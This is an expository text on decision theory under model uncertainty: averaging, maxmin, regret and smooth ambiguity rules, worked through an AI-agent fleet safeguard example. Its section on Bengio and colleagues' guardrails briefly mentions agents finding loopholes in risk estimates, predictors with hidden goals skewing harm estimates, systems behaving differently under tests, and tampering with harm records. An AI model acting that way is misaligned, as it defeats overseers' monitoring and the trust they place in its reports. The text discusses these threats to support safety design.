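The most obvious weakness of averaging is that nobody has tested the credences. A bookmaker who gives bad odds soon loses money, but someone with a bad credence in the fleet's high model may not find out for decades. Carpenter and colleagues add that probabilities lose much of their meaning when nobody can list the possible outcomes. An analyst can reserve some credence for "something else", but she must also give it a probability of failure. Suppose she reserves 0.05 and scales down the other credences. The pooled probability is 1.8% if she assumes a 10% chance of failure under the unknown model, and 3.8% if she assumes 50%. The overseer requires the safeguard only in the second case.

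Weighting the fleet's three models equally gives a pooled probability of 3.7%, which reverses the decision. Equal weighting is also less neutral than it may seem, because it depends on how the analyst divides up the list of models. Splitting the high model into two variants would raise its share of the weight from a third to a half.

Manski finds the same problem in climate science, where several dozen groups run their own models and a study usually includes whichever groups choose to take part. Researchers often average the results, partly because the average has matched the past climate better than the individual models do on average. Manski replies that algebra guarantees this, because the squared error of an average can never be larger than the average of the squared errors. For example, if the fleet's true probability of failure were 10%, the equal-weight average of 3.7% would pass this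 test despite being far too low.

Defenders of averaging can reply that a decision may not require a precise credence. If the overseer's credence in the middle model stays at 0.3, she should require the safeguard once her credence in the high model exceeds about 0.19. If every credible view put that credence below 0.05, the dispute would not affect her decision. For the fleet, though, 0.1 and 0.2 are both easy to defend, and they fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Averaging still helps by reducing the dispute to one number, even when people cannot agree on it.

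### Disputed odds and agreed odds

Suppose everybody accepts that a second fleet has a failure probability of 1.36%. An insurer that averages would charge the same for both fleets. Berger and colleagues object that averaging treats the pooled model exactly like an agreed one, so the disagreement has no effect on the decision.

For a single fleet and a single year, this is correct. But with many fleets, averaging can reflect the disagreement. If an insurer covers 1,000 fleets with agreed odds and independent failures, it expects 13.6 failures, and more than 30 would be extremely unlikely. With disputed odds, it still expects 13.6, but there is a 10% chance that the high model is right, in which case about 100 fleets fail at a cost of $10 billion. An insurer that applies 1.36% to each fleet separately will miss this risk. It should calculate the distribution of total losses under each model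 and then average those distributions.

Disagreement also makes information more valuable. If the overseer could learn which model was right before deciding, she would require the safeguard only under the high model, where it saves a net $7 million. Her credence in that model is 0.1, so finding out is worth up to $0.7 million to her. If everyone agreed on the odds, she would not need to find out which model was right and should pay nothing to do so.

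The objection still holds only for a single decision with no other exposure and no chance to learn more. In that case, averaging adds nothing for disagreement between the models. Whether it should add something depends on whether Ellsberg's bettors were mistaken to prefer known odds to unknown ones.

### Losses without a limit

The fleet's loss is fixed at $100 million, so the average stays finite. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that the average can become infinite when nobody can put a limit on the loss.

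In his main example, the logarithm of society's future consumption follows a bell curve, but nobody knows how wide the curve is. Each possible width is a model. The analyst updates her credences in the widths using a limited number of observations, then averages the curves, weighted by those credences. Under any one bell curve, the probability of an extreme outcome falls so fast that the extremes hardly matter. The average has a "fat tail", in which the probability falls much more slowly, even though none of the individual curves has one.

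As consumption approaches zero, each extra unit becomes enormously valuable, and in Weitzman's model this value rises faster than the probability of such low consumption falls. He set a minimum level of consumption, based on how much society would pay to avoid its own destruction. His "dismal theorem" shows that as this amount grows, the sacrifice society should make today for one guaranteed unit of future consumption grows without limit. No finite amount of data removes the problem.

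The fleet example would show a similar effect if, under the high model, a failure cost at least $100 million and had a one in ten chance of costing more than $1 billion, a one in a hundred chance of costing more than $10 billion, and so on. The table shows the average when the overseer counts losses only up to a cutoff.

| Losses counted up to | Expected loss, averaged over the three models |
|---|---|
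| $100 million | $1.36 million |
| $1 billion | $3.66 million |
| $10 billion | $5.97 million |
| $100 billion | $8.27 million |

Every further tenfold increase in the cutoff adds another $2.3 million. Without a cutoff, the average is infinite, even if the credence in the high model is one in a million.

Weitzman concluded that expected utility may explain why people dislike uncertain odds without also assuming ambiguity aversion. This explanation works only for catastrophes with no limit on the loss. For the original fleet, whose loss is capped, averaging the models still adds nothing to account for their disagreement.

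William Nordhaus, a pioneer of climate economics, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, explains that the tail must be very fat or people must be very averse to risk, and the harm must grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. That last condition implies that society would spend a large fraction of world income to deflect an asteroid, however tiny the chance of a collision. Nordhaus also studied falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He calculated that with a tail like the one in those data, the result would be infinite only if risk aversion were at least 4, twice the value that Weitzman considered plausible. But the countries survived these disasters, so the data are weak evidence about the end of civilisation.

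Nordhaus's point about policy seems stronger. The theorem doesn't include policies, and a terrible outcome affects a choice only if one of the options makes it more or less likely. If human approval could stop the fleet's ordinary failures but none that cost more than $1 billion, those largest losses would be no reason to pay for human approval.

Weitzman and Nordhaus also disagreed about when to average. Weitzman had averaged the upper ends of 22 studies of how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles, and took the result to mean a 5% chance of more than 7°C of warming. Nordhaus objected that if studies have independent data, an analyst should combine the data. In his example, one group has 10 observations of a quantity and another has 10,000. Averaging the two groups' upper limits gives about 0.36, while combining the observations gives about 0.02. Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions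 to the Nordhaus Critique*, answered that most climate scientists see the studies as different models, not repeated measurements from one model. If two estimates of an AI risk differ only because one rests on less data, treating them as rival models would exaggerate the danger.

Weitzman accepted that the infinity was unrealistic and easy to remove, for example by limiting the harm. But the answer then depends on where the analyst sets the limit, and she has little basis for choosing it. Later tests have not settled how far this applies to climate policy. Anthoff and Tol (2021) found that two of three climate-economy models did not support the theorem, while the third did at low discount rates (when it gave more weight to the distant future). Dethier, in *Methodologies of Uncertainty*, argues that more tests of this kind cannot resolve the dispute. Nordhaus and Weitzman both accepted that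 nobody knows how unlikely the worst outcomes are, but Nordhaus took this as a reason to leave them out of the calculation and Weitzman as a reason to include them.

An insurer can avoid most of this problem by writing a limit into the policy. With a limit of $100 million, its expected loss on the fleet is $1.36 million, however large a failure might be. Losses above the limit still fall on the firm or the public, so the overseer has to consider them. She can calculate the average loss at several cutoffs and see whether her decision changes. If the safeguard makes failures of every size 90% less likely, it is worth its cost when the cutoff is about $240 million or higher.

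## Planning for the worst plausible model

An overseer who averages needs a credence in every model, and for the fleet her decision depends on whether she gives the high model 0.1 or 0.2. The worst-case rule requires only the list of models, because it ranks actions by their largest expected loss under any of them. The fleet's worst expected loss is $10 million without the safeguard and $3 million with it, including the safeguard's cost, so an overseer who follows the rule requires the safeguard. She would require it at any price up to $9 million, whereas an overseer who averages would pay at most $1.22 million.

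An insurer following the same rule would charge at least $10 million to cover the fleet, about seven times the averaged expected loss. Filling the gaps between models on the fleet's short list would change neither answer, because a 4% chance of failure is never worse than a 10% chance. Under this rule, both answers depend only on the most extreme model on the list.

### Maxmin expected utility

The statistician Abraham Wald wrote in 1950 that a rule of this kind seemed reasonable when nobody knows the probabilities of the possible states. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave it the kind of foundation that Savage had given to the single probability, by deriving it from conditions on a person's choices. In their theory, she values an action f at

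V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)],

where u is her utility, C is a set of probability distributions, and E_P is the expected value under the distribution P. She chooses the action with the highest V. If her utility is proportional to money, this is the worst-case rule for expected losses.

Most of their axioms are conventional. They keep Savage's assumptions about ranking options, and they require that she never prefer an option that is worse whatever happens. But they weaken independence, which takes the place of Savage's sure-thing principle in their framework. Under independence, if she prefers f to g, she must still prefer f when both are mixed in the same proportions with any third option.

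An insurance example shows why somebody might reject that. Suppose exactly one of two AI systems, X and Y, has a serious defect, and nobody knows which. A fleet running the defective system has a 10% chance of failing, and a fleet running the other has a 0.1% chance. An insurer with no reason to favour either system can write $100 million of cover on a fleet that runs X, the same amount on one that runs Y, or $50 million on each. If it splits the cover, its expected loss is $5.05 million whichever system has the defect. If it puts all the cover on one system, its expected loss could be as high as $10 million. Under independence, the insurer must be indifferent between splitting the cover and concentrating it. Gilboa and Schmeidler object that this ignores hedging.

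"Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior" replaces independence with two axioms. Certainty-independence keeps the old requirement only for third options that pay the same in every state. A fixed sum does not hedge against a loss on either system, so adding it gives no reason to change one's preference. Uncertainty aversion says that a person who is indifferent between two options must like any mixture of them at least as much. If the insurer is indifferent between covering one system and covering the other, it may therefore prefer to split its cover but cannot prefer to concentrate it. The paper then proves that a person's choices satisfy all the axioms exactly when the formula reproduces them for some utility and some set C. Unless the person is indifferent between all options, the choices determine C uniquely.

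Ellsberg's pattern now involves no contradiction. If a bettor's set contains every mix from 40 to 60 red balls in the unknown urn, a bet that pays $100 on red has a worst expected value of $40, and so does the same bet on black. In the known urn, a bet on either colour is worth $50. She can value both unknown bets below $50 because the worst mix for one is the best mix for the other.

The theorem leaves considerable freedom in choosing the set C. Wald meant the set to include every distribution that might be true. For Gilboa and Schmeidler, it can also represent the person's own beliefs, which may be much narrower than the range of models other people defend. The rule is then less pessimistic than it sounds, but the axioms don't determine which models to include. An overseer could rule out the high model for no good reason and still satisfy all the axioms. Manski's complaint about Savage,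 that the probabilities only summarize hypothetical choices, applies here too.

Certainty-independence also requires the overseer to plan for the high model even if every sum in the fleet example were a thousand times smaller, with a $100,000 failure and a $2,000 safeguard. *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity* (2023) explains why this may be too strict. Someone may prefer one option to another only because it is less ambiguous, and could reasonably reverse that preference once a large fixed payment has diluted both options so much that the ambiguity hardly matters. In 2006, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini proposed a weaker axiom that lets caution vary with the stakes. The worst-case rule is a special case of their theory.

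### Mixing the worst case with the best

An overseer who finds the worst-case rule too severe can soften it with a pessimism weight, a. The alpha-maxmin rule, which dates back to work by Leonid Hurwicz in 1951, scores an action by

a × (worst expected loss) + (1 − a) × (best expected loss).

Setting a to 1 gives the worst-case rule, and setting it to 0 gives the best-case rule. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) notes that this approach works directly from the ambiguity set and needs no prior over the models in it. The formula can also guide how much capital an insurer holds.

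For the fleet, declining the safeguard scores 10a + 0.1(1 − a), in millions of dollars, and installing it scores 3a + 2.01(1 − a). Installing is better when a exceeds 1.91/8.91, or about 0.21. Even an overseer who puts 78% of the weight on the low model would require the safeguard, because it saves $7 million under the high model and costs only $1.91 million more than declining under the low one.

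*Objective rationality foundations for (dynamic) α-MEU* (Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq, 2020) shows that somebody's choices cannot separate the pessimism weight from the set. This makes it hard to say what the weight measures, though it is natural to interpret the set as what she thinks possible and the weight as how cautious she is. Suppose one insurer considers failure probabilities from 3% to 7% and plans for the worst, while another considers 1% to 9% and uses a pessimism weight of 0.75. Their price lists are identical, because both price a loss from failure as if its probability were 7% (for the second insurer, 0.75 × 9% + 0.25 × 1% = 7%), and both value a payment they receive if the fleet fails as if its probability were 3%.

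New evidence can still lead the two insurers to different figures. If an alarm sounds that is twice as likely to sound when a failure is coming as when one isn't, and each insurer revises every probability in its set, the first arrives at 13.1% and the second at 12.9%. The gap is small here, but it means nobody can work out from an insurer's past prices exactly how it will respond to bad news. Frick and colleagues also point out that nobody has found a fully general set of axioms for alpha-maxmin in terms of such choices alone, so it lacks the kind of support that Gilboa and Schmeidler gave the worst-case rule.

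Their solution is to also record which comparisons come out the same way under every model. Together with the overseer's ordinary choices, these comparisons determine both the set of models and the weight. For the fleet, the safeguard is worth buying under all three models if it costs less than $90,000, and under none of them if it costs more than $9 million. An overseer who publishes those two figures has disclosed her set, so her decision at a price between them gives some indication of how cautious she is.

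### Minimax regret

Savage disliked the worst-case rule's pessimism and suggested minimax regret instead in his 1951 review of Wald's book. The table shows each action's regret, which is its shortfall from the best action under the same model.

| Model | Regret from declining the safeguard | Regret from installing it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $0 | $1.91 million |
| Middle | $0 | $1.1 million |
| High | $7 million | $0 |

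The largest regret is $7 million for declining and $1.91 million for installing, so installing the safeguard is the better choice under the regret rule. The two rules can disagree at higher prices. At $6 million, the worst-case rule still requires the safeguard, because the worst-case total is $7 million with it and $10 million without it. Declining is better under the regret rule, because installing would waste $5.91 million if the low model is right, while declining would cost an extra $3 million if the high model is right. The most the regret rule allows for the fleet's safeguard is about $4.5 million. Because there are only two options and both are worst under the high model, the regret rule gives the same answers as alpha-maxmin with a pessimism weight of one half.

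Manski recommends minimax regret for a planner who has no credible way to assign probabilities to the models. He calls the resulting choice reasonable rather than optimal. He thinks a claim of optimality would be fragile because it would require accepting one theory and rejecting the others. He values regret partly because it measures the loss from both kinds of mistake, requiring a useless safeguard and omitting a useful one.

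Conventional statistical tests do not do this. Suppose the overseer lets the fleet run for a trial year and requires the safeguard afterwards only if a failure occurs. If the low or middle model is right, the chance that she imposes it needlessly is at most 1%, well under the usual 5% limit for false alarms. But if the high model is right, there is a 90% chance that the trial year passes without a failure and she wrongly goes without the safeguard. Her expected regret is then 0.9 × $7 million, or $6.3 million, not counting any loss in the trial year. If she requires the safeguard from the start, her regret is at most $1.91 million. An oversight regime that waits for proof of danger can therefore meet the usual statistical standard and still lead to large regret.

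A regulator who oversees many fleets could also require the safeguard for only some of them. Manski shows that when a planner can treat members of a population differently, the minimax-regret choice is to divide them between the treatments, which limits the loss from either kind of error. If the regulator required the safeguard for about 79% of fleets, her average regret would be about $1.5 million per fleet under either the low or the high model, and no other division has a smaller maximum regret. The worst-case rule would still cover every fleet. Diversifying makes sense for a medical planner unsure which of two treatments is better, but a regulator might struggle to explain to customers of the other 21% why their fleets were left unprotected.

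A more serious objection to regret is that an option nobody would choose can change the decision. Suppose the firm could also expand the fleet's work without the safeguard, earning an extra $6.5 million a year and raising the cost of a failure to $250 million. Expansion earns a net $6.25 million under the low model, so installing the safeguard now falls short of the best option there by $8.26 million. The largest regret is still $7 million for declining the safeguard, and it is $15.5 million for expanding. Under the rule, the firm would now decline the safeguard, even though it would not expand either. The statistician Herman Chernoff showed Savage that regret could behave like this. Savage first argued that it proved how good the rule was, then conceded that it was a fault. If an overseer used this rule, a firm could weaken its own safeguards by proposing a sufficiently profitable option.

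### A cutoff for implausible models

All three rules depend on which models the analyst includes, and evidence can help with that choice. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) study a guardrail, a program that checks each action an AI system proposes and blocks it if the probability of harm is above a limit. Nobody knows the true probability, so they look for an upper bound that a machine could in principle calculate from data.

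The problem can be pictured as a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory of the world, though nobody knows which one. If the guardrail averages the members' estimates of the probability of harm, the others may pull the result below the correct member's estimate. If it uses the highest estimate instead, its figure cannot be lower than the correct member's. The members are not all equally credible, so the guardrail first drops those whose theories the data have made implausible.

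The guardrail ranks the models by posterior probability, which is each model's probability given the evidence. It keeps a model if that model's posterior is at least a fraction κ (kappa), the plausibility cutoff, of the combined posterior of itself and all the models ranked above it. If κ is 1, the guardrail keeps only the most probable model, and as κ approaches zero, it keeps more. It then estimates harm by the worst case among the models it has kept.

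The main result says how low the cutoff must be. Let δ be the chance of error that the overseer will tolerate. If

κ < δ × (initial credence in the true model),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true model stays in the set at every step, however long the system runs. As long as it does, the true probability of harm is never higher than the guardrail's estimate.

The reason is that evidence rarely lowers the probability of the true model by much. If a model is true, 1 divided by its posterior probability does not rise on average as data arrive. Bengio and colleagues compare this to a share price on which nobody can expect to make money. If the price had more than a 1-in-20 chance of ever rising twentyfold, investors could profit on average by buying at the start and selling when it did. The chance is therefore at most 1 in 20, so the true model's posterior has at least a 95% chance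 of never falling below one-twentieth of its starting value.

With 1,024 equally likely models, each has an initial credence of 1/1,024, or about 0.001. For 95% assurance, the cutoff must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. The fleet has only three models, but the least probable has a credence of 0.1, so an overseer who wants 95% assurance even if that model is true needs a cutoff below 0.005.

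At a cutoff just below 0.005, the high model would stay in the overseer's set through 30 failure-free years and drop out after about 31. If that model were true, a run that long would have only about a 4% chance of happening. A cutoff of 0.05 would eliminate the high model after only eight failure-free years, a run that would happen 43% of the time if the model were true. The lower cutoff is expensive, however, because the overseer pays for the safeguard throughout the longer wait.

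The bound does not require independent data, which matters for AI agents that share a system and change from month to month. Each model assigns probabilities to whole sequences of events, so it can represent a defect shared by all the fleets or an update in March that makes the agents more dangerous. Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound for independent data, under which the guardrail needs to find only the model with the highest product of posterior and harm probability. That bound holds once there is enough data, but the proof does not establish how much is needed.

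Both results assume that the true model is on the list with a credence above zero. Suppose a coin is fair, but the list contains only a coin biased towards heads and another equally biased towards tails. The posterior will swing forever between near certainty in one false model and near certainty in the other. A low cutoff doesn't help if the true model isn't listed. Even if it is listed, the overseer needs a lower bound on its credence, and the only one she can guarantee is the smallest credence on her list.

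The cautious set also helps if someone might tamper with the evidence. Suppose one model predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when somebody records harm. While the records are accurate, the data cannot distinguish the two models, so their relative credence does not change. With a low enough cutoff, the guardrail is very likely to keep both in the set. If the first model counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can then block the first attempt to falsify the record, before false data make that model look implausible.

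### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a "bandit", a standard problem named after slot machines, in which an agent repeatedly picks an action and receives a random reward. The agent had 10 actions, each with ten yes-or-no features. A hidden pattern determined which features counted towards the reward, and each of the 1,024 possible patterns was a model. If a reward exceeded a threshold, set at roughly the average reward of the best action, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The actions with high rewards were therefore also the dangerous ones, as may be true for a company whose earnings conflict with safety.

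Each of the 10,000 episodes lasted up to 25 steps, and the agent learned about the pattern from its rewards. The researchers compared guardrails that estimated harm in different ways and tried several limits on the probability of harm per action.

| Guardrail | Effect on deaths and reward |
|---|---|
| All-knowing (uses the true model) | Almost no deaths at strict limits, but many at a limit of 10% |
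| Averaging (weights models by their posteriors) | No deaths at strict limits; frequent deaths at looser ones, generally with less reward than the all-knowing guardrail |
| Cautious, cutoff near 1 | Few blocked actions and frequent deaths; more reward up to the point where early deaths cut it short |
| Cautious, middling cutoff | Similar to averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
| Cautious, cutoff near 0 | Almost every action blocked, so few deaths and little reward |

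The all-knowing guardrail failed at the 10% limit because the risks added up. If every action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one in 25 steps is about 93%. An overseer setting a per-action limit must therefore account for how many actions the agent takes. Keeping the yearly probability of failure below 1% across 1,000 independent actions would require a limit of about 0.001% per action.

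The cautious guardrail's results are discouraging for anyone who wants both a strong mathematical guarantee and a useful agent. A strong guarantee requires a very low cutoff, which blocked almost every action even when the limit on harm was loose. Higher cutoffs let the agent work, but the guardrail then had no consistent advantage over averaging. At high cutoffs, it still overestimated harm more often than the theory guaranteed, but mainly for fairly safe actions. It usually underestimated the danger of actions with a true 50% chance of causing an explosion.

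The comparison favored averaging, though, because the agent's starting credences were exactly right. The researchers drew each hidden pattern at random from the 1,024 possibilities, and the agent began with equal credence in all of them. People overseeing real agents can't count on such accurate credences. If the agent had begun with far too little credence in the dangerous patterns, the averaging guardrail might have approved many more fatal actions. The experiment therefore gives a fair idea of how much caution reduces the agent's performance, but much less evidence of how much caution helps when the credences are wrong.

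Bengio and colleagues list overcaution among their open problems, along with the difficulty of calculating posteriors for realistic models and the possibility that an agent will learn to find loopholes in the risk estimate. Several of the same researchers have since focused on a related danger, that the system estimating the risk might have its own goals. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a predictor only to explain a fixed body of data, and never rewarding it for the consequences of its predictions. They argue that such a predictor is unlikely to underestimate harm systematically, because that would require coordinated errors across many questions, and nothing in the training would favour them.

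The new guardrail compares the predictor's estimated chance of harm if an answer is given with the chance if it is withheld, and blocks the answer if the difference is too large. Because the predictor is meant to match the posterior, which already averages over the models, the worst case among plausible models no longer sets the limit. Bengio and colleagues state that their safety argument holds relative to that posterior, not to the truth, and that it does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data. If the design works, an overseer could trust that nobody had deliberately skewed the 1.36% estimate for the fleet, but she would still have to decide whether to act on it when one of her models gives 10%.

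### How one model can dictate the answer

Suppose somebody proposes a fourth model, under which the fleet has a 50% chance of failure. The worst expected loss without the safeguard rises from $10 million to $50 million, and an insurer that plans for the worst has to multiply its premium by five. The proposer only has to get the model onto the insurer's list, without persuading anyone that it is likely.

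The table shows the most an overseer would pay for the safeguard before and after the new model is added. When averaging, she gives the new model a credence of 0.001 and scales down her credences in the others.

| Rule | Three models | With the fourth model |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | $1.22 million | $1.27 million |
| Alpha-maxmin, pessimism weight 0.25 | $2.3 million | $11.3 million |
| Minimax regret | $4.5 million | $22.5 million |
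| Worst-case rule | $9 million | $45 million |

Minimax regret does not help here, although Savage hoped it would avoid the pessimism of the worst-case rule. Its limit also rises fivefold, because going without the safeguard carries a large regret under the new model. Alpha-maxmin now calls for the original $2 million safeguard at any pessimism weight above about 0.04. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has raised further objections to maximin as a basis for regulation.

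Defenders of these rules can reply that the fault lies with the list of models. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, accept that the chosen action can depend heavily on which possibilities are considered. They call an unjustifiably narrow list "incredible certitude" and someone whose list is needlessly wide a "nihilist". But they admit that "credible" has long been hard to define in any deep way. An insurer and a regulator who disagree about whether to include the fourth model would each accuse the other of one of these errors.

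Evidence would settle this case fairly quickly, because a model that predicts failure every other year loses credence with each year that nothing fails. If it starts with a credence of 0.001, a cutoff of 0.00005, about the highest that gives 95% assurance of keeping the model if it is true, would remove it after five failure-free years. The overseer would have required the safeguard in the meantime anyway, because of the high model. The cost of wrongly adding a model would fall mainly on firms paying inflated premiums, or on overseers considering much more expensive safeguards.

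Other models are much harder to rule out. Someone might claim that the agents will behave well until a particular update and then have a 50% chance of failing. Before the update, this model fits a clean record as well as the low model does, so failure-free years do not count against it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some simple theories could fit any amount of data and still classify harmless actions as harmful. An overseer also cannot dismiss every such claim as a trick, because AI systems do change with updates, and some behave differently when they detect a test.

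For models like this one, the initial credence decides whether the cutoff keeps or drops them. The worst-case rule was supposed to avoid credences, but it still needs rough ones. The overseer does not have to say whether her credence in the fourth model is 0.001 or 0.002, as long as both are on the same side of the cutoff, which helps when nobody can defend a precise number.

But the amount an overseer would pay then depends heavily on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.005, she would pay up to $45 million for the safeguard if her credence in the fourth model were 0.0051, but only up to $9 million if it were 0.0049.

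## Weighing disagreement by degrees

A jump like that is hard to defend, since nobody can tell a credence of 0.0049 from one of 0.0051. Smooth ambiguity aversion avoids the jump by keeping every model on the list and letting each one's influence grow gradually with its credence and the loss it predicts. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005) proposed the rule in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, and economists have since applied it to financial markets and climate policy.

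### Two averages and a curve

The rule has two steps. The overseer first works out the expected utility of an action under each model separately, exactly as she would if everybody agreed on that model. She then passes each of these figures through an increasing function φ (phi) and averages the results, using her credences in the models as weights:

V(f) = w₁φ(U₁) + w₂φ(U₂) + w₃φ(U₃),

where U₁ is the expected utility of action f under the first model, and so on. If φ is a straight line, this is model averaging. If φ is concave, meaning that it flattens as utility rises, a model that predicts a bad result pulls the total down by more than an equally credible good one pulls it up.

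Suppose a bettor facing Ellsberg's urns thinks the unknown urn holds either 40 or 60 red balls and gives each a credence of one half. A $100 ticket on red is worth $40 under one model and $60 under the other. The average is $50, but if φ is concave, the average of φ(40) and φ(60) is less than φ(50). The same is true of a ticket on black, so she prefers the known urn for both colours without acting as if the worst mix were certain.

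The argument for the rule rests on three assumptions about how people choose. First, they follow expected utility when the odds are known. Second, they also follow it when they bet on which model is right, though they may dislike risk more or less in those bets. Third, they value an ordinary action the same as a bet that pays, under each model, the sure sum they consider as good as the action under that model. The curve φ measures the difference between their attitude to risk when the odds are known and their attitude when they bet on models. As Klibanoff and colleagues explain, someone may guess that an expert has a 20% chance of being the best informed and still trust that 20% less than a 20% chance in a fair lottery.

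They regard the separation of belief from taste as the rule's main advantage. Under the worst-case rule, someone who plans with a wider set of models may have less information or may be more cautious, and we can't tell which from her choices. Under this rule, the credences represent what she believes, and φ represents how much she dislikes disagreement. An insurer and an overseer can therefore agree on credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the fleet, still reach different decisions, and identify exactly where they differ.

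### The exponential form

To use the rule, we have to choose a shape for φ. The exponential is the usual choice, partly because it is the only shape, apart from a straight line, for which adding the same amount of utility to every outcome of two options never changes which one is better. With an exponential φ, an annual licence fee that the firm pays in any case would therefore not affect its decision about the safeguard.

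If utility is proportional to money, the exponential form turns the expected losses L₁, L₂ and L₃ into a single sum that the overseer would consider just as bad:

(1/θ) × ln(w₁e^(θL₁) + w₂e^(θL₂) + w₃e^(θL₃)).

Theta (θ) is the strength of ambiguity aversion. Losses are in millions of dollars, so θ is per million dollars. At θ = 0.3 and without the safeguard, the three exponentials are 1.03, 1.35 and 20.09, and their sum weighted by the credences is 3.03. The logarithm of 3.03 is 1.109, and dividing by 0.3 gives $3.70 million. The same calculation with the safeguard, including its cost, gives $2.15 million, so the overseer installs it.

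| Theta | Without the safeguard | With it, cost included | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (averaging) | $1.36 million | $2.14 million | Decline |
| 0.1 | $1.90 million | $2.14 million | Decline |
| 0.3 | $3.70 million | $2.15 million | Install |
| 1 | $7.70 million | $2.19 million | Install |
| 10 | $9.77 million | $2.77 million | Install |
| Infinite (worst case) | $10 million | $3 million | Install |

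The choice changes at a theta of about 0.13. At a theta of 0.3, the overseer would pay at most about $3.5 million for the safeguard, compared with $1.22 million under averaging and $9 million under the worst-case rule.

Both ends of the table follow from the formula. When θ is small, the result is close to the average expected loss plus θ/2 times the variance of the expected losses across models, and the second term vanishes as θ falls to zero. When θ is large, the exponential of the largest loss dominates the others. The result is then close to the high model's $10 million minus ln(10)/θ, a deduction for the model's low credence that shrinks towards zero as θ grows.

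The variance also explains why the safeguard does so well. The safeguard cuts each model's probability of failure by 90%, which cuts the average loss by 90% but the variance by 99%. Someone who dislikes disagreement is therefore paying both to reduce the average loss and to nearly eliminate the disagreement between models.

Unlike averaging, the rule distinguishes the fleet from one that everybody agrees has a 1.36% chance of failure. The second fleet counts as $1.36 million at any θ, because there is only one model. At θ = 0.3, disagreement adds $2.34 million to the figure for the first fleet.

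The rule's result also depends on the size of the stakes. If every sum in the example were a thousand times smaller, the overseer would value the unprotected fleet at $1,361, almost exactly the average, and would decline the $2,000 safeguard, while the worst-case rule would have her buy it. Now suppose an insurer with the same theta covers ten identical fleets that all have the same unknown probability of failure. The expected losses are then $1 million, $10 million and $100 million, and the rule gives about $92 million. That is $9.2 million a fleet instead of $3.70 million, so accumulation risk brings the insurer's valuation most of the way to the worst case of $10 million a fleet.

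### An adversary who pays for each shift

Hansen and Sargent also derive the exponential formula, but they start from robust control, a branch of engineering that designs controllers, such as autopilots, to keep working when the machine differs somewhat from the equations describing it. The designer imagines an adversary who chooses the errors in these equations to do as much damage as possible, but who is penalized for large ones.

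In the fleet example, the adversary chooses new credences q in place of the overseer's credences w. He wants to make the expected loss as large as possible, and he pays 1/θ for each unit of relative entropy between the new credences and the old. He therefore maximises

q₁L₁ + q₂L₂ + q₃L₃ − (1/θ) × D, where D = q₁ln(q₁/w₁) + q₂ln(q₂/w₂) + q₃ln(q₃/w₃).

Moving a little more credence to a model gains him that model's loss and costs him (1/θ) × (ln(q/w) + 1). At his best choice the net gain must be the same for every model, because otherwise he could do better by moving some credence from one to another. So ln(q/w) equals θL plus a constant, and each new credence is

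q = w × e^(θL) / S,

where S is the sum of w × e^(θL) over all the models, which makes the new credences add up to 1. Putting this back into the penalty gives a cost equal to the new expected loss minus (1/θ) × ln S. When the adversary subtracts that cost from the expected loss, only (1/θ) × ln S is left, which is the smooth rule's formula.

At θ = 0.3, the adversary moves the credences from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to about 0.20, 0.13 and 0.66. The expected loss rises to $6.78 million, and subtracting the $3.08 million penalty leaves $3.70 million. Putting all the credence on the high model would raise the loss to $10 million but the penalty to $7.68 million, leaving only $2.32 million, which is why the result stays well below the worst case.

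The shifted credences depend on the action. With the safeguard in place, the high model's weight rises only from 0.10 to 0.13, because the adversary gains little by moving credence among models that predict similar losses. The overseer's real credence in the high model stays at 0.10 whichever action she considers, and she would use that figure, not 0.66, to predict how often fleets fail.

### When every model on the list may be wrong

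The adversary can only move credence among the listed models. However small the penalty, he cannot raise the fleet's failure probability to 20%, because no listed model puts it above 10%. The rule therefore protects against bad weights but not against bad models. Even the theory of robust control blurred this distinction. Doubt about the models motivated the work, but as Hansen and Sargent read them, the axioms that other economists built to describe it express doubt about the weights.

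Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, give the second kind of doubt its own place. They call the listed models "structured", because each has a scientific or practical argument behind it. Around them lie "unstructured" models, which are just other probability distributions that nobody defends. The adversary may now replace a structured model with any unstructured one, paying λ (lambda) for each unit of relative entropy between the two, and the decision-maker plans for the structured model that leaves her worst off. Written for losses, the value of an action is

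the maximum, over structured models q and all distributions p, of (expected loss under p) − λ × D(p, q).

When λ is infinite, the adversary never leaves the list, and this becomes the ordinary worst-case rule. A smaller λ means more fear that the list is wrong. Suppose λ is $100 million. The adversary starts from the fleet's high model and raises its failure probability from 10% to about 23%. After his penalty for leaving the list is subtracted, the unprotected fleet counts as a loss of $15.9 million, compared with a total of $3.7 million with the safeguard. Distant models matter less than near ones, so the paper calls the unstructured models a "protective belt" around the structured ones.

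This fear remains even when everyone agrees, because the one model on the list might be wrong. A fleet with an undisputed failure probability of 1.36% would count as $2.3 million at the same λ. Hansen and Sargent set out a version that combines the two kinds of caution, with a separate penalty for each. With θ at 0.3 and λ at $100 million, the disputed fleet counts as $8.5 million without the safeguard and $2.3 million with it.

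The axioms behind the new criterion use two rankings. The first puts one action above another only if it is better under every structured model, after allowing for errors in each, so many pairs of actions remain unranked. The second ranking governs actual choices, so it has to cover every pair, and it resolves the open cases pessimistically. Safety boards seem to work in a similar way, since everyone can rule out some options but the board must still decide on the others.

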